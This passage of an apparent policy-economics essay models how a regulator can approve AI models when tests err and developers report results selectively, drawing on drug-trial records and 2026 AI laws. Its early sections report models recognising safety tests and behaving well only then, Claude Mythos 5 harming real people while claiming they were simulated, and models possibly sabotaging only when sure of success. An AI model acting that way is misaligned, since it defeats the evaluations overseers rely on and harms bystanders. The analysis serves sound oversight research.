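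Better behaviour doesn't always mean lower risk, either. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Claude Mythos its best-aligned model so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In the running example, this is like increasing the harm from a mistaken approval, which raises the standard of evidence a regulator should require.

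### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. By December, OpenAI said its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use.

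Even a good test becomes uninformative if a small share of unsafe models recognise it and always behave well in it. For the 95/5 test, once that share exceeds about 11 per cent, a pass no longer raises the posterior probability that a model is safe to 0.8, and a regulator that knew this would refuse every model. If the share were 30 per cent and the regulator didn't know, it would approve 38 safe models and 20 unsafe ones in every hundred and lose 42.

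The clearest recent evidence comes from a July 2026 test of hacking abilities by UK AISI, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute reported no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulations of the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often stated, for reasons that did not hold up, that the people it was targeting were simulated and part of the test. In one comparison, six of the seven models frequently took such actions even in situations where they said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

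Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The answer matters to a regulator because only better training would carry over to ordinary use. The institute also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some results because the model recognised simulations too often for the researchers to trust their conclusions.

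They recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model says that the situation is simulated. The example supports this advice by showing that test awareness weakens a regulator's grounds for approval more than its grounds for refusal. When 30 per cent of unsafe models recognise the test, a model that passes is only 65 per cent likely to be safe, but one that fails is still 95 per cent likely to be unsafe.

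Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use, but it dates from April, before the difficulties with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had also warned in November 2025 that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. Making scenarios more realistic doesn't help much if the model is waiting for a better opportunity.

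### More tests and what they cost

Repeating a test would solve much of the problem if its errors were independent from one run to the next. A model that passed the 95/5 test twice would then be 99.6 per cent likely to be safe. But suppose that of the five in every hundred unsafe models that pass, four recognise the test and would pass it every time. A second pass would then raise the probability that a model is safe only from 93 to 94 per cent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people could make a similar mistake with safety research done by AI agents, by combining results that contain undetected systematic errors into an overconfident assessment.

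Repeating a test does help detect behaviour that appears only some of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour about four times in five, and ten runs would all miss it about one time in ten if each run had the same independent chance of showing it.

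Each test run costs money, however, and more thorough runs cost more. UK AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use in a test changes how capable the agent appears. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer may lose customers to a less careful competitor if it delays a release for more testing.

The approval rule affects how much a developer will spend on research into a better test. Suppose research could improve the 95/5 test to 98/2. With a bar of 0.927, the developer's chance of approval would rise only from 0.410 to 0.423, so the developer would pay at most 0.013 of the value of approval for the research. Under the graduated rule, the chance would rise from 0.26 to 0.34, and the developer would pay up to about 0.08 of that value. Under the certainty-only rule, the developer would pay nothing, because the better test would still be inconclusive.

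## When developers can run tests in secret and report selectively

So far, the regulator has seen every test a developer ran. A committed rule sets a decision for each posterior, and the regulator can't work out the posterior after a good result without knowing how many bad results the developer withheld.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a worthless test passes any model with probability 1/2, whether or not the model is safe. A developer that runs it five times in secret gets at least one pass with probability 31/32. A regulator that knows the test is worthless ignores the pass and keeps its posterior at 0.4, but one that mistakes it for a good test will approve nearly every developer.

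Good tests can also mislead when developers choose which results to report. Suppose a developer secretly runs the 95/5 test several times on each model and reports one pass if it gets any. If the test's errors are independent across runs, each extra run gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. The last column of the table shows the payoff of a regulator that believes the developer ran the test only once, and so approves every model with a reported pass.

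| Secret runs per model | Unsafe models with at least one pass | True posterior after a reported pass | Regulator's payoff per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.62 | −0.56 |

A regulator that knew the number of runs could correct for it. If it doesn't know, it can't distinguish a developer that ran the test once from one that ran it ten times, so it can no longer use a bar of 0.927 to decide which of them to approve. It could require three passes instead of one, since only about 1 per cent of unsafe models would pass three times in ten runs. But a developer that could run the test hundreds of times could get three passes even with an unsafe model.

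The certainty-only rule avoids this problem, because a result that proves safety still proves it no matter how many other results the developer hides. Secrecy therefore mainly threatens approval bars below 1, which a regulator needs when every available test makes mistakes.

### Why hiding bad results can fail

Grossman and Milgrom's argument that silence reveals a sender's evidence also works when there are many possible test results. Suppose the regulator allows a wider release the more confident it is that a model is safe, and everyone knows that each developer has run exactly one test. After the test, the probability that the model is safe is 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, each equally likely. If nobody reported anything, the regulator would assign every model the average probability, 0.4. Developers with 0.8 or 0.5 could then get a wider release by reporting their results. Once they did, the average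 among the silent developers would fall to 0.15, so those with 0.3 would report too. Only developers with 0 would stay silent, and the regulator could infer their result. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) points out that unravelling depends on everyone knowing that the developer has a result to show. Suppose instead that half of all developers have had no chance to test and can't prove it. If the developers with 0.3 or 0 also stay silent, the average for all silent developers is about 0.32. A developer with 0.3 now does better to hide its result, so unravelling stops there. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye introduced models of this kind in 1985.

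The same doubt arises when developers can run extra tests in secret. A developer that reports one pass may have run no other tests, so the regulator can't conclude that it is hiding bad results.

### When a promise adds nothing

Hart and colleagues show that once the evidence exists, committing to a rule often does nothing to bring out hidden results. In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth only 30. Without a promise from the dean, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, and the dean pays everyone who shows nothing 50, the average value of that group.

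Committing to a pay scale wouldn't help the dean. To get professors with bad evidence to show it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those who showed nothing, although they are worth less. Paying both groups 50 brings salaries closer to what the professors are worth than any such scale. More generally, Hart and colleagues prove that commitment doesn't help the receiver if senders can hide evidence but not forge it, all senders want as high a reward as possible, and the receiver does worse the further the reward is above or below the right one. Their work builds on Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's finding that a receiver that can only accept or reject doesn't need commitment to achieve its best outcome.

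This is consistent with Gao and Luo's case for commitment. Their rule works because developers read it before they choose their tests, whereas the professor's evidence already exists when the dean announces the pay scale. A regulator that published its rule after developers finished testing would lose most of the benefit of commitment.

The result also needs senders to agree on what they want. In another of the paper's examples, half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have evidence that they are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. The dean can promise 75 to anyone who shows nothing and 30 to anyone who shows bad evidence. Professors with bad evidence then reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean overpays the others by 15 but pays these professors what they are worth. Without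 the promise, the dean would have paid everyone 45, which is 15 too low for those without evidence and 15 too high for those with it. AI developers that all want approval are more like the professors in the first example.

### Secret tests after a public one

In drug approval, a company registers some trials publicly and may run others in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) models this situation. The sender first runs a public test, and the receiver sees the test and its result. The sender then learns how many more tests it can run, secretly runs as many as it likes, and reports whichever results it chooses. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could have run.

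Being able to test in secret can hurt the developer. One of the paper's examples fits a regulator that refuses a model below a one-third probability of safety, allows a restricted release between one third and two thirds, and allows a full release above that. These decisions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are safe. If the developer could promise to run no further tests, its best public test would prove 400 models unsafe and leave the other 600 with exactly a one-third probability of safety, for an average payoff of 1.2.

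Now suppose half of all developers can run one more test in secret. At a posterior of one third, such a developer would run a conclusive test and report the result only if it proved the model safe. That would win full release for about 100 of the 200 safe models. Only 100 of the 500 models without a second reported result would be safe, so the regulator would refuse them all. Developers that couldn't run a second test would lose their restricted release because the regulator couldn't tell them from those hiding a bad result.

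A developer could avoid this suspicion by running a stricter public test that leaves 300 models with a two-thirds chance of being safe and proves the rest unsafe. Those 300 would already get full release, so the developer would gain nothing from further tests. But its payoff would be only 0.9. The regulator would do better, because it gains from releasing models with a two-thirds chance of being safe and only breaks even on those with a one-third chance.

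Dai and colleagues' main theorem covers settings in which the sender always wants a higher decision and the receiver makes a higher one when it is more confident. The sender can get its full-commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the number of extra tests, if and only if the sender's best public test never leaves the receiver with a posterior at which further proof would help the sender. Otherwise, every equilibrium gives the sender less than that payoff under some beliefs about the number of extra tests, such as the belief that every number up to some large limit is about equally likely.

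The proof compares senders that can run different numbers of tests. A sender that can run one more test than another can copy everything the other does, then run a conclusive test and report the result only if it is favorable. If the full-commitment outcome still held, each additional test a sender could run would raise its payoff by at least a fixed amount. With enough tests, the payoff would exceed the highest possible payoff.

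The difficulty disappears if the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender can run. For example, a sender known to have three extra tests can run three uninformative ones and report them all, which proves that it is hiding no results.

With only approval and refusal, as in the running example, secret tests need not change anything. After the lenient test, a model at 0.8 already has approval, and no further evidence can get a model at 0 approved. But Dai and colleagues find that if there is no limit on how many tests a sender might have run, there is another equilibrium, in which the sender reveals everything in its public test. The receiver assumes the worst about any evidence short of proof, which it can always justify by supposing that the sender is hiding another result. A case-by-case regulator could thus get the full 0.4 if developers expected it to be this suspicious, and a certainty-only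 rule would ensure that they did.

### When every test is secret

Arieli and Stewart also remove the public test, so the receiver sees only what the sender chooses to report. The receiver knows only how likely the sender is to have been able to run any given number of tests. They find that the sender can still do as well as if it had to report everything, provided that it can always run at least one test and that the receiver can respond to unexpected evidence with a decision harsh enough to deter the sender from showing it.

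Suppose every developer in the running example can run exactly five secret tests. The developer designs a test that passes every safe model and 3.6 per cent of unsafe ones, runs it five times, and reports a pass if it gets one. About one unsafe model in six will pass at least once, so the probability of safety after a reported pass is 0.8. The outcome is the same as with the lenient test. If the developer had run the test only once, a pass would have meant a 0.95 probability of safety. The regulator discounts this to 0.8 because it expects the developer to report the best of five runs.

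Secrecy therefore leaves this regulator no worse off, but only because it had nothing to lose. The regulator also has to know how likely each number of tests is. If it thought developers could run only one, it would set the posterior at 0.95 and approve with too much confidence.

### Limiting what developers can prove

A regulator might instead control which claims developers are able to prove. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender that learns in secret, using any test it likes, and then sends one of a fixed set of messages. Some messages are certificates that the sender can use only if its own belief has reached a certain probability. A certifier would therefore have to check everything the developer knew, not just one good result chosen from many.

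Suppose the only certificate available to an AI developer states that its model is at least 90 per cent likely to be safe. The developer might plan to run a strict test and claim the certificate when it is 95 per cent confident that the model is safe. But nobody can see which test it ran, so it could loosen the test slightly, reach only 94 per cent, and get the same certificate more often. It would keep loosening the test until it reached exactly 90 per cent. The regulator foresees this, so it infers a probability of exactly 90 per cent if the developer presents the certificate and zero if it doesn't.

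Escudé proves that whenever a certificate can improve on the sender's payoff at the prior, the receiver in every equilibrium is as sceptical as the evidence allows and learns everything the sender discovered. The receiver may still learn little, because the sender discovers only what it needs for the certificate. In this example, the regulator's payoff without committing to an approval rule is 0.22 per model, the same as under a committed bar of 0.9.

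If developers could prove a finding only when it was certain, they would have to find out whether each model was safe, and the regulator would get the full 0.4. If they instead had to report every finding, they would go back to the lenient test, and a case-by-case regulator would get 0. This analysis assumes that a conclusive test exists and costs nothing, so it has the same limits here as the certainty-only rule.

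A new certificate also changes how the receiver interprets silence. In another of Escudé's examples, a sender with a prior of 0.5 gets a payoff of 2 by claiming to know nothing. Once a certificate for 0.9 exists, the receiver stops believing that claim, so the sender has to try for the certificate and its expected payoff falls to about 1.67.

### Registering tests in advance

Another response is to make developers say what they will test before they see any results. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, study an analyst who reports selected statistics to a decision-maker, as a drug company might to a regulator. If their interests conflict, many sensible decision rules can't work without a plan registered in advance. Registration makes more rules possible and still lets the decision-maker use the analyst's expertise in choosing the test. Under the best rules for testing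 a hypothesis, the analyst registers a valid test, and the decision-maker assumes the worst about any statistic the analyst leaves out. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing pre-analysis plans*, the decision-maker commits to its rule before the analyst chooses a plan, the same order as in Gao and Luo's model.

For example, a developer could register five runs of the 95/5 test, and the regulator could promise to approve the model if at least three passed. Missing runs would count as fails, so hiding a result would never help the developer. If errors were independent, the regulator would approve 99.9 per cent of safe models and 0.1 per cent of unsafe ones, and would gain almost 0.40 per model. It would lose 0.14 per model if it instead mistook the best of five runs for the only one.

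Registration can also restart unravelling, because a developer can no longer claim that it never ran a registered test. But registration doesn't make developers choose informative tests, so the regulator still needs a committed approval rule or a hostile rival.

Plans also go out of date. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) observes that researchers usually can't foresee or write down the best response to every contingency. It cites one project in which researchers registered ten additional plans, 368 pages in total, to study new outcomes. AI evaluators face similar surprises, such as GPT-6 Astra's refusals in OpenAI's tests. A regulator that counted every departure from the plan as a failure would punish honest corrections, but accepting any explanation would let developers report selectively again.

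### Two records of the same drug trials

Antidepressant trials offer an unusually good measure of selective reporting because the same companies reported results to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and medical journals. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency already has each trial's design, so a company can't hide a trial or change its main outcome afterwards, as it could when publishing in journals.

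*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared FDA reviews with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

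In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials appeared to be positive, but the FDA's figure was 51 per cent. The published results also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective than the full record did. The researchers could not tell how much of this was due to companies and how much to journals rejecting unwelcome results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, with 13,747 patients. By then, medical journals had made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and report results. All 15 positive trials were published in agreement with the FDA's conclusions, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the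 older drugs.

Of the eight negative trials that were still missing or misreported, six were unpublished. The company behind the other two combined them in one article and accounted differently for patients who dropped out, which produced a positive result. AI developers can similarly choose how to score refusals, so a registry would have to record the scoring method as well as the test.

We can't credit the improvement to registration alone. Turner and colleagues note that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have caused it anyway, and four drugs are a small sample. Enforcement was also weak, with over $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9 per cent of the 4,209 trials due to report results in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. They also note that Merck was slow to release data from post-approval trials linking its painkiller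 Vioxx to heart problems. The FDA's record was complete for trials that a company needed for approval, which suggests that a regulator gets fuller reports when it can still refuse approval.

### Private entries on an AI leaderboard

The clearest AI evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

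To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. A developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from that chance variation. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a second model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may have been real, since developers also use private tests to find the better version.

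Competition made this worse because each company wanted the top place. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could enter several versions and the other developer only one. Single-slot approval could have the same effect if the regulator didn't see every test. But the leaderboard measured users' preferences, and a developer may behave differently when the test concerns safety and a regulator will act on the result.

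Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and set a public limit on each company's private versions, such as three at a time. Publishing every score restores the assumption that the regulator sees every result. The limit is a weaker remedy, but in Dai and colleagues' model a known limit is enough, because a developer can show that it has reported every test it could have run.

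### Who could expose a missing test

A similar study of AI safety reports would need a complete list of the tests each developer ran, because readers can rarely tell from published material alone whether a bad result is missing. The leaderboard therefore shows that AI companies will report selectively when the rules allow it, but not how often they report safety tests selectively.

A duty to report all results works only if someone can find out about unreported tests. A registry helps with tests that developers have to register, and employees may know about the rest. Whistleblower protection gives the regulator a chance to learn about hidden results, though it doesn't reveal every test.

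Suppose a model has failed the 95/5 test once, and the regulator would accept a later pass at face value. A second run has an 8 per cent chance of a pass. If a developer caught hiding the first result would lose the approval and pay a penalty equal to its value, a 7.5 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it from hiding that result and trying again. If it could run ten more tests instead of one, its chance of at least one pass would rise to 42 per cent, and the chance of exposure would have to be 30 per cent to deter it. But more hidden tests would probably involve more staff, and so more people who might report them.

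A rival with access to the model can run the missing test itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic could have done when they tested each other's models. It doesn't need to know what the developer found, and the developer gains little from hiding a failure that a competitor will reproduce. A rival without access can only look for traces of hidden tests, as Singh and colleagues did. They could count Meta's private entries on the leaderboard but couldn't see the final scores. Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked for Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models on the leaderboard and had never used private versions before the study. The companies that used private testing most presumably knew about the practice too, but they had little reason to expose it.

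## Whether a regulator can keep a promise to refuse

A penalty for hiding tests or a rule against approving doubtful models deters developers only if they expect the regulator to enforce it. Suppose the evidence suggests that a model is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Approving it is worth 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75 to the regulator and refusing it is worth nothing, but under the certainty-only rule the regulator must refuse. Developers who believe it will refuse run conclusive tests, so the regulator never faces this choice, but developers who doubt it have a reason to produce inconclusive evidence.

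Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because the best rule to announce is no longer the best one to follow when the moment comes.

### How strong a promise has to be

Suppose the regulator would lose *K* by breaking its promise, perhaps through lawsuits or lost trust. It will break it whenever the value of approval, 5*p* − 4, is greater than *K*. The highest bar it can hold is therefore (4 + *K*)/5, and a lone developer will aim for exactly that bar.

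| Cost of breaking the promise | Highest bar the regulator can hold | Regulator's payoff per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

So the regulator can insist on certainty only if breaking its word would cost it as much as a safe model is worth.

Developers may not know how firm the regulator is. Suppose one of them runs the lenient test, which leaves half its models at a posterior of 0.8, and then waits to see whether the regulator yields. If a refusal is final, this is worthwhile only when the regulator is more than 80 per cent likely to yield. But if the developer can come back with more evidence, any chance that the regulator will yield makes it worth starting with the lenient test. If the regulator stands firm, the developer can still run a conclusive test on the same models and win approval for the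 safe ones, which make up 40 per cent of all its models.

### Refusing or asking for more

The chance to resubmit also helps the regulator, because refusing a model for now loses much less value than refusing it for good. At a posterior of 0.95, a conclusive test would let the regulator approve the 95 per cent of models that are safe and refuse the rest, which is worth 0.95, compared with 0.75 for approving now. Waiting for that test is better unless the delay destroys more than about a fifth of the value. If the delay destroyed only 5 per cent, a regulator that had made no promise would still refuse until the posterior reached about 0.99.

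This works only if the developer comes back. If it stops testing and insists on an answer, the regulator must again choose between 0.75 and nothing. The outcome therefore depends largely on which side can end the process.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this contest as drug approval. A company pays for research as it goes, and everyone sees the results as they come in. The company always wants approval, while the regulator wants to approve only good products. Good results strengthen the regulator's belief that the product is good, and bad results weaken it, until the belief either meets the standard for approval or falls so low that the company gives up. The paper compares three arrangements and matches each to a period of American drug regulation.

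| Arrangement | Standard for approval | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The company can apply only once, and the other side must take it or leave it | Lowest: the break-even point | Early 1900s, when doctors judged drugs on whatever evidence companies offered |
| The regulator can keep asking for more, and neither side can bind itself | Highest | After the 1938 law that followed 106 deaths from a toxic medicine |
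| The regulator announces a standard before research starts | In between | After the 1962 law that followed the thalidomide birth defects |

If research is free and delay does no harm, the first arrangement gives the same result as the lenient test, and the other two both reveal the truth. A patient regulator that can keep asking for more research therefore doesn't need to promise anything, which is a serious challenge to the case for commitment.

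### When the regulator has to promise to say yes

When research costs money, a regulator that doesn't pay for it and hasn't committed to a standard keeps asking for more. The company foresees this and gives up early or never begins. Henry and Ottaviani show that the best standard to announce is more lenient than the one the regulator would otherwise insist on, because a reachable standard keeps the company testing after a disappointing result.

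The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose evidence builds up gradually, delay itself does no harm, and reaching a bar of 0.8 would cost the developer an average of 0.14 times the value of an approval. Solving Henry and Ottaviani's model for this case gives the following results.

| Announced bar | Posterior at which the developer gives up | Chance of approval | Regulator's payoff |
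|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9999 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

The best bar is about 0.98. A regulator that could not commit would still want more evidence at 0.98, and a developer that knew this would not start testing at a prior of 0.4. Here the regulator has to promise to approve a model once it reaches the bar. The certainty-only rule would fail because no finite amount of this research produces certainty.

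Henry and Ottaviani note that the best announced standard is time-inconsistent. It is higher when the starting belief is higher, so the regulator would like to raise it as good results come in. Both sides gain if the regulator can keep to the original standard. Henry and Ottaviani also cite McClellan, who finds that the regulator can do better still by lowering its standard after bad results to keep the company testing, though never below the break-even point.

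However, commitment doesn't always serve society best. If research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm, the combined payoff of the company and the regulator is highest when the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application. The regulator in the model ignores the company's costs and profits, so it demands too much proof. A regulator that counted them would sometimes commit to a stricter standard than it would apply without committing, to discourage companies from running expensive trials of little public value. An AI regulator that cares about catastrophes that harm outsiders would presumably give developers' testing costs less weight.

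### How a safe rival makes refusal cheaper

Henry and Ottaviani study a single company and leave competition to later work. The models of commitment with several developers assume that the regulator keeps its promise whatever the consequences. Neither addresses whether competition makes the promise easier to keep. The argument here extends the running example and is not a published result.

Suppose the regulator has already approved a rival's model that it knows to be safe and that meets most of the same needs. A second safe model then adds a value *v* of less than 1, while an unsafe one would still cause a loss of 4. The second column below shows what the regulator would gain by approving a second model at a posterior of 0.95. The third shows the highest approval threshold it could keep to if it lost 0.2 by breaking its promise.

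| Value a second safe model adds | Gain from approving it at 0.95 | Highest bar the regulator can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 1 |

When a close substitute is on the market, the regulator can insist on certainty even if its promise to refuse is weak. Suppose a developer expects its rival to test truthfully. If the developer aims for a posterior of 0.84, it reaches it with probability 0.48, but the regulator will yield only if the rival's model has turned out to be unsafe. The developer's chance of approval is therefore 0.48 × 0.6, or about 0.29, whereas truthful testing gives it 0.4. Competition has much the same effect as single-slot approval, but the regulator can still approve both models if both are safe.

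The effect depends on the rival being likely to succeed. At a prior of 0.1, two truthful rivals are enough but one isn't, because with only one the regulator will probably have no safe alternative. If every developer is vague, the regulator has no proven alternative and is again fully tempted to give in. The argument also doesn't help much with a model that can do something no other model can, such as design a new class of medicines.

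Rivals beyond the regulator's reach can have the opposite effect, because refusing a domestic model prevents less harm and has greater downsides if customers will turn to an untested foreign one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to address this worry in his proposals for American regulation. He would combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China and on Chinese access to data centres outside China, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

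### How firmly drug and food regulators have held

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of a regulator with a credible standard. It can put proposed human trials on hold. Henry and Ottaviani cite figures showing that it did so for 8.9 per cent of 1,410 applications in 2013, and later authorised half of those. Refusals at this stage are thus often temporary. The agency didn't necessarily give in, since companies may have answered its objections.

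A harder case came in 2021, when the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Only one of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the company's main trial, taken alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. The agency instead used accelerated approval, which let it rely on the drug's effect on a protein in the brain. It could say it had kept to the law because this second, easier standard was also legal. An AI rule with a similar exception for urgent or promising models would give developers a reason to seek it.

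Food law offers an even closer parallel to refusing a model that is 95 per cent safe. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the FDA to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1977, after studies in rats, the agency moved to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener widely sold in the United States. Consumers objected, and Congress suspended the ban within the year. In January 2025, the agency withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 under the same clause, although it did not think the mechanism by which the dye caused cancer in rats applied to humans. Manufacturers had other red colourings. These cases fit the idea that a regulator can hold to a rigid rule more easily when a substitute exists, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

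### What can bind a regulator

The saccharin episode also shows the limits of statute, the strongest of the available devices. A law can take away the regulator's power to approve anything below the bar. The legislature can still change the law, but that is slow and public, and a developer that stopped testing in the hope of an amendment could wait for years. But if the law demands more than any available test can show, the regulator has to refuse safe models until the legislature acts.

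Courts can enforce a rule if someone has the right to sue when the regulator breaks it. A competitor with a proven-safe model would have the motive and the money to challenge a lenient approval. But a judge can't easily check the regulator's posterior (how confident it is that a model is safe after seeing the test results), because an official who wants to approve a doubtful model can simply report being more confident. It is easier to check whether a model passed a named test, since the result is on record, so an enforceable rule may have to specify tests and pass marks. That brings back the problem that fixed tests go out of date and become targets for developers.

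Published thresholds have the same weakness if they refer only to "acceptable" risk. Thresholds that refer to test results make it obvious when the regulator breaks its promise to refuse, which gives it more reason to keep that promise.

Reputation can hold a regulator to its promise to refuse, even without a law. The regulator gains 0.4 on each model when developers believe the promise, so it would lose 1.2 if they stopped trusting it for the next three models, which is more than it could gain by breaking the promise once. This looks like a strong incentive, since new models arrive every couple of months. It is weaker for an official who will soon leave office, and for an exceptional model worth ten ordinary ones. A regulator that developers already believe also gets no chance to show that it would refuse, because they don't bring it doubtful models.

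### What AI law now fixes in advance

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States contains the kind of committed rule the theory describes. They mostly require developers to write their own rules.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power to refuse. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. They don't need approval before release, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the code of practice, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk before testing, applies them itself to decide whether to go ahead, and gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The Commission has not said what evidence would lead it to order a recall, so it regulates case by case, after release.

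California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous abilities and how it weighs test results when deciding on release. The company must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The state does not choose the tests or approve releases. A company that no longer wants to follow one of its own rules can change it by publishing a revised framework with its reasons.

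New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor signed it on the understanding that amendments would replace the ban with duties close to California's. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, calls the California and New York measures transparency laws and notes that Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

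The only federal arrangement is the voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. In the example, this corresponds to a *K* close to zero.

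### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish frameworks much like California's, with risk thresholds they choose themselves, and to pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they comply.

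Licensed verification organisations would also assess the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit its tests and methods to the Commerce Department in advance. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, one that the pollution auditors in Gujarat lacked when plants hired them.

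Under the bill's standard, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A case-by-case regulator would apply the same standard even without a committed rule. In the running example, this standard sets a bar of 0.8, at which the lenient test leaves the public with no gain. To get more informative tests, the standard would have to require more than that benefits outweigh risks.

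The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Otherwise, developers could release models without permission. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the bill would override state laws that imposed new duties on the same subjects, and that industry has objected to its audits and data-sharing requirements.

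### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

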